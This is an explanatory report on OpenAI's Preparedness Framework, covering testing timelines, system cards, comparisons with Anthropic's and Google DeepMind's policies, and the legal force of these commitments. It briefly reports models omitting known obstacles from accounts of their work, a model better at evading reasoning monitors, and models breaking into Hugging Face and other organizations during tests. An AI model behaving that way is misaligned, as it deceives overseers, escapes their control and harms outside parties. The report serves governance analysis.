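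The second account, in the same Financial Times article as Adler's criticism, came from eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing. They said that staff and outside groups now had only days to assess new models, compared with months in the past. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 before its release in 2023. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous capabilities were found only after two months. Some testers had less than a week to test o3, which was about to be released.

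OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly through automation. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, thought the company balanced speed and thoroughness well. In the framework published that week, OpenAI also defended automated tests as a way to keep up with more frequent releases.

Automation saves time where it can replace human work, such as grading a thousand multiple-choice answers. It helps less with the sort of problem the GPT-4 tester described, which people found by working with the model for weeks. A Deep Dive might find such a problem, but the 2025 framework doesn't require a Deep Dive for every release.

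There is a more exact record for a recent model. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the schedule was:

- **26 October:** SecureBio gets access to the model.
- **30 October:** It sends OpenAI its preliminary findings.
- **6 November:** It receives updated versions that are candidates for launch.
- **13 November:** It delivers its final report.
- **17 November:** OpenAI releases the model.

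SecureBio had 18 days to test the model, far less than the six months for GPT-4 but more than some testers reportedly had for o3. In its first round, it found that a version with the biological filters off refused only 2.1% of requests to help evade the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. OpenAI then supplied a new version that refused all of them. The versions with full safeguards had blocked these requests throughout, so the weakness probably never reached ordinary users, but the filters can fail and OpenAI can turn them off for trusted customers.

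With only a week, SecureBio could have reported the problem but not tested the updated versions. Even with 18 days, it finished four days before the release, which left little time for another round if the fix hadn't worked, unless OpenAI postponed the launch.

### What OpenAI promised to publish

The 2023 framework mentioned system cards as an existing OpenAI practice but didn't require them. Its rule on visibility covered the board and OpenAI's staff. OpenAI had separately promised the White House in July 2023 to publish reports on significant new models, and it described the framework as one way of meeting the promises it made that month.

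In 2025 OpenAI promised to publish its tests, its reasons for release and its safeguards, but only for "major deployments", which it does not define. It uses a different term, "covered deployment", for releases that it has to test, so it could test a model under the framework and then decide that the release was too minor to report on. OpenAI's announcement said it would publish its findings with each frontier model, which implies that they should come out together, but the framework sets no deadline.

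### The late and missing cards

#### GPT-4o

OpenAI published the system card for GPT-4o on 8 August 2024, 87 days after launching the model. At launch it said only that GPT-4o didn't score above Medium in any category, and that a card covering all the model's forms of input and output would follow. The new voice features were not yet generally available in May, so OpenAI could reasonably delay reporting on them. It had little reason to delay the rest of the card, because people were already using the text version and OpenAI had finished the tests.

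#### Deep research

OpenAI launched deep research on 2 February 2025 for subscribers to its most expensive plan. It published the system card 23 days later, on the day it extended the tool to cheaper plans. In the card, OpenAI said it had completed its safety tests and internal reviews before the first launch. That addresses the concern that it had released an untested product, but doesn't explain why subscribers had the tool for three weeks before anyone outside the company could read the results.

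#### GPT-4.1

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025, the day before the new framework, and never published a separate system card for it. A spokesperson told TechCrunch there would be none because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". Adler told TechCrunch that system cards were the AI industry's main tool for transparency about safety testing, and noted that publishing them was voluntary.

A month later, when OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT, Heidecke gave a fuller reason, saying that the model offered no new way of interacting with it and was less intelligent than o3, which already had a card. OpenAI also launched a web page with results from its routine safety tests, including some for GPT-4.1.

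Heidecke's argument is fairly strong for the most severe risks, since a weaker model is unlikely to cross a threshold that a stronger one has not. But o3 came out two days after GPT-4.1, so nobody outside OpenAI could have compared the two on the day GPT-4.1 launched. GPT-4.1 was also better at coding than GPT-4o, the general model many developers were replacing with it.

#### Pro versions

OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of some models, which use more computing power on each answer. When it released o3-pro on 10 June 2025, it referred readers to the o3 card because o3-pro and o3 used the same underlying model.

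This reason is weaker than it sounds, because extra computing power can make the same model more capable, and the framework calls for tests at the most capable settings. Even a small gain over o3 could have mattered, because OpenAI issued its warning about High in biology only eight days after releasing o3-pro.

OpenAI has since done better in at least one case. Its 2026 card for GPT-5.5 also covers how it evaluated GPT-5.5 Pro.

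### The Deployment Safety Hub

OpenAI now collects its cards on a website called the Deployment Safety Hub. In late November 2026, the latest entries included a new image generator and monthly updates of OpenAI's smaller language models.

OpenAI's practice has changed a lot since GPT-4.1, and a similar model would very probably get at least a system card addendum today. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published on 7 October, is a system card for an update to two smaller models that were about two weeks old. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers another smaller model, GPT-6.1 Terra.

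These shorter documents can still be substantial. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), about a model for life science research, has results from eight biology tests and sections on the other two Tracked Categories and on who may use the model.

OpenAI has also published safety information before a model's general release, the reverse of what it did with deep research. It published a card for GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026, 13 days before the general release, while the model was available only in a limited preview. It announced Astra's Critical rating two days before it released the model and its card.

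#### Reading the cards as a record

Many cards depend on earlier ones. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, from December 2025, describes the safety approach for GPT-5.2 as largely the same as in the cards for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. When OpenAI updated two of the GPT-5.6 models in August 2026, it rated them again but referred to the July card for the safeguards. This avoids repetition, but the evidence for how well a safeguard works on the newest model may come from an older model.

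The settings can also differ within a single card. For the August models, OpenAI ran its ordinary safety tests, such as those on mental health, at the lowest level of reasoning, because most people use the models that way. The results therefore don't show how the models behave when they reason for longer.

OpenAI can also edit a card after publishing it. The main cards have change logs, and GPT-6 Astra's log lists corrections and additions from 22 September, almost three weeks after the release. Logging changes is better than making them silently, but anyone who cites a card should note which version they read.

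### Checking the GPT-6.2 card against the 2025 promises

OpenAI published the GPT-6.2 card on 17 November 2026, the day it released the two models, Astra and Sol. It put the preparedness assessment near the front, as the second section, whereas the equivalent section in the September card for GPT-6 Astra began on page 71.

| What the 2025 framework promises | What the card contains | Met? |
|---|---|---|
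| Scope of testing | Lists of tests for each Tracked Category, mostly grouped by the threshold they inform | Yes |
| Capability evaluations for each Tracked Category | Sections on biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | Yes |
| Reasoning for the deployment decision | Ratings, threat models and a description of the safeguards | Partly |
| Other decisive context | Several unfavorable findings about the models | Impossible to check |
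| Safeguards, if beyond High | Sections on safety training, jailbreaks, real-time safeguards and security controls, among others | Yes |

OpenAI gives more than a minimal account of the first two items. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, notes that biology alone takes up pages 7 to 22 of the card. Some of the tests are exploratory. In one, the model had to predict which hypotheses would be supported by 21 unpublished experiments from seven academics. In another, the outside firm Sequitur Research examined how much of a simulated laboratory project Astra could do alone.

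The third item is the weakest. In the passage that Mowshowitz quotes from the assessment, OpenAI rates both models Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology, and Astra High in self-improvement. It then says it has applied its "strongest safeguards yet". This describes OpenAI's response to the ratings but doesn't show that it was enough, because those safeguards could still be too weak for OpenAI's most capable models yet. OpenAI had not rated a Sol model Critical before (GPT-6 Sol was High), so the decision covered a second, smaller model with that level of hacking ability.

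Nobody outside OpenAI can confirm the fourth item, because only the people who made the decision know what decided it. OpenAI did publish bad news. It reported that both models had become easier to jailbreak during development, which led it to adjust what they refuse. It also reported that both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their accounts of their work, and that in some tests the new Astra was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for reporting the jailbreak problem plainly, but the finding about monitors alarmed him.

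#### What a reader still can't see

OpenAI has not published the two internal reports, including the Safeguards Report's assessment of residual risk and how effective each safeguard had to be. It hasn't published the SAG's recommendation either, so readers of a complete system card might not learn that Leadership disagreed with the SAG. Readers may not know that something has been left out, because the framework doesn't require OpenAI to mark its redactions.

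OpenAI could publish the SAG's recommendation in one sentence. It already publishes the scores that would suggest a model has reached High in biology. If it published equivalent scores for safeguards, readers could see how close a release came to failing.

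## How does it differ from Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks?

OpenAI has the firmest written rule for halting development, while Anthropic commits to more outside review and Google DeepMind sets out the most specific security levels. All three companies judge for themselves whether their safeguards are good enough.

According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. Anthropic published the first that September, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic still listed version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, effective 8 July 2026, as current. The latest known version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is 3.1, dated 17 April 2026. OpenAI's current version is the oldest of the three by a year.

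In the table, a safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough. ASL-3 is Anthropic's name for protections it introduced in May 2025. RAND, a research organization, devised a scale for rating how well a company protects its model weights. Higher levels are meant to stop more capable thieves.

| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 | Google DeepMind, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
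| Risks covered | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Known and new biological or chemical weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment |
| Thresholds | High and Critical in each area | One for each threat | Critical levels for severe harm, and lower "tracked" levels for some risks |
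| What a crossing requires | Safeguards before release at High, and during development too at Critical | Protections listed for each threat; a "strong argument" for safety is only a recommendation to the industry | A finding that the remaining risk is acceptable, with a safety case at critical levels |
| Security levels | A High standard with example controls, but no Critical one | ASL-3 controls now; roughly RAND level 4 recommended to the industry for later thresholds | RAND levels from "2+" to 4, as recommendations |
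| What would stop development | A Critical model for which OpenAI has not specified adequate safeguards | Lacking a strong safety case when well ahead of competitors, or falling short of competitors that all have one | Inadequate security for the weights |
| Who decides | The chief executive or a delegate; the board may reverse the decision | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" |
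| What outsiders check | Optional tests and opinions | Some Risk Reports, and compliance with procedures about once a year | Whatever the company considers appropriate |
| What is published | System cards for major releases | Risk Reports every three to six months, system cards and safety goals | Safety reports on leading models |

### Which dangers have a threshold

Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, the only area in which OpenAI has rated a model Critical. A model with Astra's hacking skills would not cross a threshold just because a criminal could use it, though those skills could still matter under the policy if they made sabotage by a misaligned model more plausible. Anthropic says it deals with other risks through other policies.

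OpenAI's framework has a gap on misalignment that the other two don't. Its nearest equivalents to their misalignment levels are its Research Categories, which have no binding thresholds. Anthropic has a threshold for AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage leading to a later catastrophe. Anthropic is particularly concerned with the systems AI companies use internally, since those could influence how their successors are trained and tested. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) devotes about 60 pages to this threat. Google DeepMind has a tracked level for a model with enough stealth and awareness of its situation that the company "cannot rule out" the model seriously undermining human control.

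Only Google DeepMind has thresholds that cover manipulation and nuclear weapons, though a single threshold covers nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological weapons. It calls the manipulation threshold exploratory, whereas OpenAI moves immature subjects to a research list or drops them. An exploratory threshold commits a company to more than OpenAI's approach does, but the company may have to act on tests it does not trust much.

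#### How large a harm

OpenAI's framework covers harms that cause thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which makes its scope unusually clear. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and gives existential threats and the fundamental destabilization of global systems as examples. An attack that killed 5,000 people would meet OpenAI's definition, but it is unclear whether it would meet Anthropic's. Anthropic is more specific about new biological and chemical weapons, where its concern is events at least as bad as COVID-19.

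Google DeepMind's thresholds for misuse refer to "additional expected harm at severe scale", while OpenAI's definition covers only the size of the harm. Expected harm also depends on probability, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths counts as 1,000 expected deaths.

OpenAI also publishes its five criteria for choosing Tracked Categories. Google DeepMind says only that early research pointed to its four areas, and Anthropic leaves its criteria to its Risk Reports. OpenAI's choices are easier to criticize because readers can check whether a particular danger meets the criteria.

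### Helping a novice make a known biological weapon

All three frameworks cover this danger, but each describes the threshold differently. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it meaningfully helps someone with a basic relevant background create a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021. Anthropic's threshold requires significant help for people with, for example, an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, and the help must extend to deploying a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. A model reaches Google DeepMind's threshold if, in the framework's reference scenarios, it helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm at a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.

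Suppose a model could guide a student through growing a known pathogen but could not help spread it. OpenAI would probably have to rate the model High. Anthropic could argue that the model was below its threshold, since its definition includes deploying the weapon. Google DeepMind's rating would depend on how much harm the student could do without help spreading the pathogen. The model might reach only the tracked level, which covers attacks whose harm would be significant but not severe.

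#### What each company must do

Once a model reaches High capability, OpenAI must secure the weights and have sufficient safeguards against misuse before release. Anthropic promises to keep or improve its ASL-3 protections, which include filters at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers (programs that block dangerous requests and answers), controls on which trusted users may bypass the filters, and rewards for people who report jailbreaks. An outsider with access could test whether new filters meet that minimum by running the same attacks on the old and new filters. OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" risk but doesn't name an existing set of safeguards to compare them with.

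Before an external release, Google DeepMind must develop safeguards, assess the remaining risk and support its conclusion with a safety case. It may skip the capability assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if its governance function accepts the risk. It requires no safeguards against misuse for internal use or further development. It recommends securing the weights at "2+", which is RAND level 2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. Since May 2025, Anthropic has excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its ASL-3 security standard covers. It argues that a terrorist is more likely to get an unguarded model through a universal jailbreak than through theft.

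#### Which models are over the threshold

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its ASL-3 protections as a precaution because, it later explained, it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make weapons. OpenAI made the same kind of decision about ChatGPT Agent two months later and has rated its flagship models High in biology ever since. In 2026, Anthropic went further and said that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had reached its threshold for known weapons. It judged them to be below its threshold for new weapons but still added protections against those.

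Google DeepMind had placed no model over its critical level by July 2026. In Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026), Helen King, its vice president of responsibility, said the company would not launch a model reaching that level without appropriate mitigations. Gemini 4 Argon came later, so her statement does not establish whether that model reached the critical level. Google at first withheld it from the public, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026), and assessed it against both the critical and the tracked levels in October.

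The difference probably has more to do with the thresholds and how each company handles uncertainty than with Google's models being much worse at biology for over a year. OpenAI and Anthropic have both treated a model as having reached a threshold when they could not rule it out. Google DeepMind instead sets an "alert threshold" below the critical level and investigates when a model reaches it. If it decides that the model is still far from the critical level, it may move the alert threshold. This gives it a safety buffer, which OpenAI lacks, but the buffer protects people only if the company does not keep moving the threshold as its models improve. Anthropic once required a sixfold buffer but dropped it in October 2024, saying the science of testing was not mature enough to support a precise figure.

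### Automated AI research

The companies differ most on when automated research becomes an emergency. OpenAI's lagging indicator of Critical capability is progress at five times the 2024 pace, sustained for several months. Anthropic's threshold is progress at twice the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, if automation is a plausible cause and even greater acceleration seems likely to follow.

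In Anthropic's example, better algorithms and more computing power together multiply the effective scale of AI training by nine in a normal year. At twice that pace, scale would grow by a factor of 81 in a year. At five times the pace, it would grow by a factor of 9⁵, or about 59,000, if the pace lasted a year. The comparison is loose because OpenAI measures generations of models instead of effective scale, but it shows how much faster progress could become before OpenAI's late sign appeared. OpenAI could still act earlier if it recognized a superhuman AI researcher.

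Anthropic also counts a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Google DeepMind has one level for a substantial acceleration over historical rates and a higher one for a model that can do the work of any Google team improving AI at roughly the same cost. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant acceleration of AI research from end to end, although AI was automating some parts of the work. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High in self-improvement the following month. These findings are compatible because High requires only that a model be as useful to each researcher as a good assistant.

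OpenAI's Critical threshold is harder to reach, but crossing it has a stricter consequence, the halt in development. Anthropic made a comparable promise in 2023. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, it committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic now promises to delay only in certain situations that depend on its competitors, though it says it would "strongly consider" a pause in others. Otherwise, crossing the research threshold commits it to projects such as logging and analyzing all critical AI development work. Google DeepMind recommends RAND level 4 for the higher of its two levels but allows itself to accept less if it considers the security adequate.

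In November 2026, Anthropic said it had activated part of its policy, according to a Financial Times report summarized in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

### Who decides and who can check

At Anthropic, the chief executive shares the final decision with the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. OpenAI's chief executive can decide without the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). Anthropic's board must also approve changes to the policy, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose directors. At OpenAI, Leadership approves changes, and the board can intervene but doesn't have to approve them. These differences make it harder for one person to loosen the rules before a launch at Anthropic, although the officer is still an employee.

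The independent analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the tracked levels and the "2+" security standard but says the new governance section lacks detail. The section is a single paragraph and names no committee or job title, so an outsider could not tell whether the right person had approved a release.

Anthropic has the most detailed rules for outside review. At least one external reviewer must see the full text of a Risk Report, apart from legally required redactions, if the report covers a model over the research threshold and the public version omits information an outside researcher would need. Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. The reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and the trust must approve them. For any other Risk Report, Anthropic has to arrange an outside review only if the trust asks for one, and that review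 may be private. In either case, the review can end after the board has seen the report.

At least 200 Anthropic employees receive the complete Risk Report, while OpenAI's employees may ask for a summary of test results and the SAG's recommendation. Anthropic briefs its board every quarter on reports that the company may have broken its policy, whether or not the company finds them justified. OpenAI promises to investigate such concerns, but its framework sets no schedule for telling the board about them.

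Another difference is that Anthropic sets public safety goals with deadlines. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that on 6 October 2026 the company completed a system for finding jailbreaks in its biological weapons filters, almost three months early. To meet the goal, the system had to match everything found by participants in Anthropic's reward program. Anthropic graded the result itself, but readers can compare it with a goal the company set in February. Anthropic has also set a date of 15 January 2027 for a policy on the pace of AI development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). OpenAI has given no date for its next framework.

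### What OpenAI borrowed

OpenAI acknowledges in footnotes that its Capabilities and Safeguards Reports parallel those Anthropic introduced in October 2024, and that Meta's framework partly inspired OpenAI's five criteria.

OpenAI did not adopt Anthropic's practice of publishing safeguards reports. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is a redacted version of the internal document in which Anthropic made the case for Claude Opus 4's protections. OpenAI puts much of the same kind of evidence in its system cards. Anthropic's example suggests that a company can publish such a report without revealing details that would help attackers.

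Judging a model's abilities separately from its safeguards was a large change for OpenAI, but Google DeepMind also assesses what a model could do without mitigations before it assesses the risk that remains with them. Anthropic has since moved toward a single Risk Report, which covers abilities, threats and protections together and must explain whether the benefits justify the risk. OpenAI's method shows more clearly whether a model crossed a threshold, while Anthropic's more directly addresses how much danger remains, which is what matters to the public.

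### How outsiders have compared them

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, compared seven companies' testing in July 2025. Its *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes Anthropic's biology and chemistry reporting on Claude Opus 4 as highly detailed, with more than ten evaluations, and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro as moderately detailed. It also records whether the companies compared their models' results with those of humans and other AI systems.

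A companion sheet, the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), credits only Anthropic with a controlled trial of how much a model helps people. Groups of eight to ten participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The trial was closer to the real danger than a multiple-choice test, but the groups were small and nobody had to do laboratory work. OpenAI's one-hour quizzes tested ChatGPT Agent only with its safeguards in place.

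The institute gave Anthropic credit for the amount and detail of its testing, but Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* questions whether the tests measured the right thing and whether they supported Anthropic's decision to activate ASL-3. A company can test thoroughly and still measure the wrong thing, for example by reporting ten careful tests of textbook knowledge when the real obstacle is laboratory skill.

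## Does the framework bind OpenAI?

The framework binds OpenAI only partly. The law now enforces some of OpenAI's safety promises, mostly through the Frontier Governance Framework (FGF), the compliance document from May 2026. The strictest promise in the Preparedness Framework, to halt development of a Critical model, appears to be voluntary.

### What the text commits OpenAI to

The 2025 framework contains both firm and loose promises. OpenAI writes that it "won't deploy" very capable models until it has built sufficient safeguards. But it will use outside testers only if it decides that a release warrants them, and only "when available and feasible". The SAG "may opt" to consult an independent expert. Even the firm promises depend on Leadership's judgment, and Leadership can change the framework, which OpenAI calls a "living document".

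Coggins and colleagues used affordance theory, which studies what an object makes possible and for whom, to examine how much the framework guarantees. They sorted its provisions by whether they allow, encourage, discourage, request, demand or refuse an action. People can work around a request, but not a demand or a refusal. The study covered the provisions for Leadership, the SAG and the board's safety committee. It also compared the topics the framework covers with the 24 kinds of risk in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue drawn from the research literature.

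Coggins and colleagues found nothing in the framework that they could class as a demand on OpenAI. They classed testing for parts of three of the 24 kinds of risk, and research on another three, as requests. The framework only allows OpenAI to test for the other 18. They classed even the board's power to reverse a decision as a request. The one rule they classed as a refusal stops the SAG from blocking Leadership, so it works against caution. They concluded that the framework does not guarantee any practice for reducing risk.

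One of the main reasons Coggins and colleagues give for finding that the framework makes no demands is that it is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". Hardly any document could pass this test, since a statute or a contract is also only text. It binds people because a court or regulator may act if they ignore it, and Coggins and colleagues acknowledge that they did not systematically study the regulation around the framework. Their count of risks shows how narrow the framework is rather than how binding, and OpenAI tests for some of the missing risks, such as bias, under other policies.

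One of the study's arguments relies on outdated information. It questions the safety committee's independence because a May 2024 announcement named Sam Altman as a co-leader, but he had left the committee a year before the study came out. The study's point that the chief executive is free to reject the SAG's advice still holds.

### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for their most advanced models. According to a legislative analysis, a developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Lawmakers had cut the maximum from $10 million.

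PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* summarizes the other main duties. A large developer must review its framework every year and publish and explain any material change within 30 days. It must publish a report on each new model by the time of release. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or misstate its compliance with its framework, though reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties.

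The law largely lets the company decide what its framework says. This gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise less, because a company can be fined for breaking its own strict rule, while a competitor with a vaguer rule runs less risk of a fine.

In the European Union, the AI Act sets the binding duties, and a Code of Practice gives developers a way to show that they meet them. OpenAI says the code requires it to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, protect its models from theft and document the results in a Model Report. At least every six months, it decides whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. If it finds that it has not followed its framework, it must draw up and carry out a plan to correct this.

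The possible fines are much larger than California's. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) gives the maximum as €15 million or 3% of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in sales, 3% would be $300 million, or 300 times California's maximum for one violation.

### The Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI wrote the FGF to meet both sets of rules. It covers cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation, and it has three tiers of capability for each of the first three:

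| Danger | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Gives help equivalent to public resources, or material help with known methods | Nearly the same as High, with a reference to small organizations | Same as Critical |
| CBRN weapons | Adds little to a search engine, or gives experts minor help | Same as High in biology and chemistry | Same as Critical in biology and chemistry |
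| Loss of control | Completes complex tasks below expert level, and deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted tests | Works at roughly expert level on long tasks, and can reliably evade many kinds of monitoring | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring cannot reliably rule out that it is evading control |

The Preparedness Framework has no direct equivalent to the loss-of-control tiers. It splits loss of control between AI self-improvement and several Research Categories. OpenAI calls the tiers exploratory except where they concern self-improvement.

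OpenAI sets no tiers for harmful manipulation, which it defines as the strategic distortion of human behavior, including election interference. It calls its approach "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Monitoring is also part of how OpenAI has handled persuasion since dropping it from the Preparedness Framework, but manipulation now appears in a document that OpenAI wrote for regulators.

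The FGF also covers much smaller harms, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident. But OpenAI used nearly the same capability thresholds in both documents. A model might help someone kill 60 people without being capable enough to reach Tier 2, so the lower harm threshold may make less difference than it seems to.

OpenAI's figure also covers only deaths, while the Californian definition includes both deaths and serious injuries. A chemical attack that killed 20 people and badly injured 500 would qualify under that definition. The omission probably has no legal effect, because the FGF says elsewhere that it covers every catastrophic risk under the Californian law.

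### Which promises have legal force

OpenAI names the FGF, not the Preparedness Framework, as its official framework under California law. In its announcement, OpenAI said the Preparedness Framework includes practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". A promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework is therefore probably voluntary.

| Promise | In the FGF? | Likely status since May 2026 |
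|---|---|---|
| Test covered models before release | Yes | Binding |
| Report on a model's risks | Yes | Binding |
| Hold back a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable | Yes | Binding, but OpenAI judges what is acceptable |
| Halt development of a Critical model until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No | Voluntary |
| Have misalignment safeguards before large-scale internal use of a model that is High in cybersecurity | No | Voluntary |
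| Stay more protective than a reckless competitor when lowering safeguards | No | Voluntary |

No court is known to have ruled on this division, and a regulator could dispute it. The FGF refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how OpenAI makes release decisions, so those procedures might count as part of the binding document.

Voluntary promises can also have legal consequences if OpenAI misleads people about them. If it said it had halted work on a Critical model but secretly continued, California could sue over the false statement even if the halt was optional. Separately, the 2025 restructuring agreements require OpenAI's directors to consider only its mission when they decide safety questions.

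### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of the Californian law came in February 2026, before the FGF existed. Days after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that the company had broken its own framework and therefore the law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI was treating the model as High in cybersecurity but did not appear to have the misalignment safeguards that go with that rating.

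The dispute is about two neighboring columns in a table. In the safeguards column, OpenAI requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. In the risk column, it describes the danger of a model evading its controls as arising "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", the ability to work for long periods without human direction.

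OpenAI applies the condition in the risk column to the safeguards too. In the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, it said it had recently realized that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

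OpenAI's reading makes some sense, because each safeguard in the table is meant to address the risk beside it. But the framework's list of Research Categories already suggests a misalignment report for any model that has long-range autonomy and is High in a Tracked Category. If the cybersecurity rule also applied only to autonomous models, it would do little more than make that report mandatory.

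The framework's appendix lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" as one of the claims OpenAI can use to show that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm. So even on the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI could have complied by showing that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked autonomy. The remaining disagreement is over whether OpenAI had to show this or could assume it until evidence of autonomy appeared.

OpenAI would have had trouble showing that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It admitted that it had no robust tests for this and relied on substitutes. Some of its results also suggested the opposite. OpenAI thought the model's success in simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and a US government testing center saw the model still making progress on hard problems after tens of hours. However, the model solved none of the long attack challenges in Irregular's CyScenarioBench.

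OpenAI was also monitoring internal use, but only by reviewing the model's actions afterward. It conceded that this would not have been adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment.

The critics have the better argument. OpenAI rated the model High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of capability, but treated it as lacking autonomy because it had no evidence that the model was autonomous. A consistent precautionary approach would have assumed autonomy too. Still, OpenAI disclosed the weakness of its tests and monitoring, so this looks more like a self-serving reading of a badly drafted rule than an attempt to hide a breach.

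By early December 2026, the complaint about this release had led to no publicly known finding, penalty or other official outcome. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. OpenAI said it would clarify the wording in future versions of the framework, but it has not published a new version.

The dispute resumed in July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. In a second article, Nolan (2026) quotes the Midas Project's founder as saying the models clearly had long-range autonomy, "so where are the safeguards now". OpenAI could no longer rely on its February defense, though it could argue that a hacking test is not a large-scale internal deployment. Several experts also thought the models had reached Critical, which should have triggered the halt. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about this.

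In February, Nolan described OpenAI's safety commitments as legally binding in California, but in July she called the Preparedness Framework a voluntary commitment. Both may have been right when she wrote them, since OpenAI published the FGF in between.

### What regulators have done

Regulators have so far concentrated on the break-in at Hugging Face. On 3 August, the attorneys general of Iowa and 14 other states told OpenAI to preserve its records and said it may have violated consumer protection and privacy laws. Their letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), also asked OpenAI to stop internal tests that push its models toward advanced hacking until it showed that it could run them safely. Stopping would have made the Preparedness Framework harder to apply, because OpenAI needs such tests to find out whether a model is High or Critical. OpenAI's warning about Astra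 four days later was based partly on recent tests.

California opened a formal investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September. *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball) also mentions reports of a widening federal inquiry into OpenAI and other developers. California sued in mid-November. *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and monitoring. *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (Scripps News, 2026) reports that the suit also accuses the company of deceptive safety claims. A deception claim could succeed even if the promise was voluntary, so the case may also test safety promises OpenAI made outside the FGF.

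In October, the European Commission's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), citing Euronews, says the office asked because it found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. Anthropic's models had also broken into outside organizations during tests. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) says Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could begin that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

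The Commission's main legal difficulty is that the AI Act exempts research, and both companies' incidents happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents might still count as failures of risk assessment, but some legal experts doubt that the Act covers them. Californian law is clearer because its definition of catastrophic risk expressly includes risks from developing a model as well as from deploying it. If the European exemption applies, control of a Critical model before its release would depend more on OpenAI's voluntary rules.
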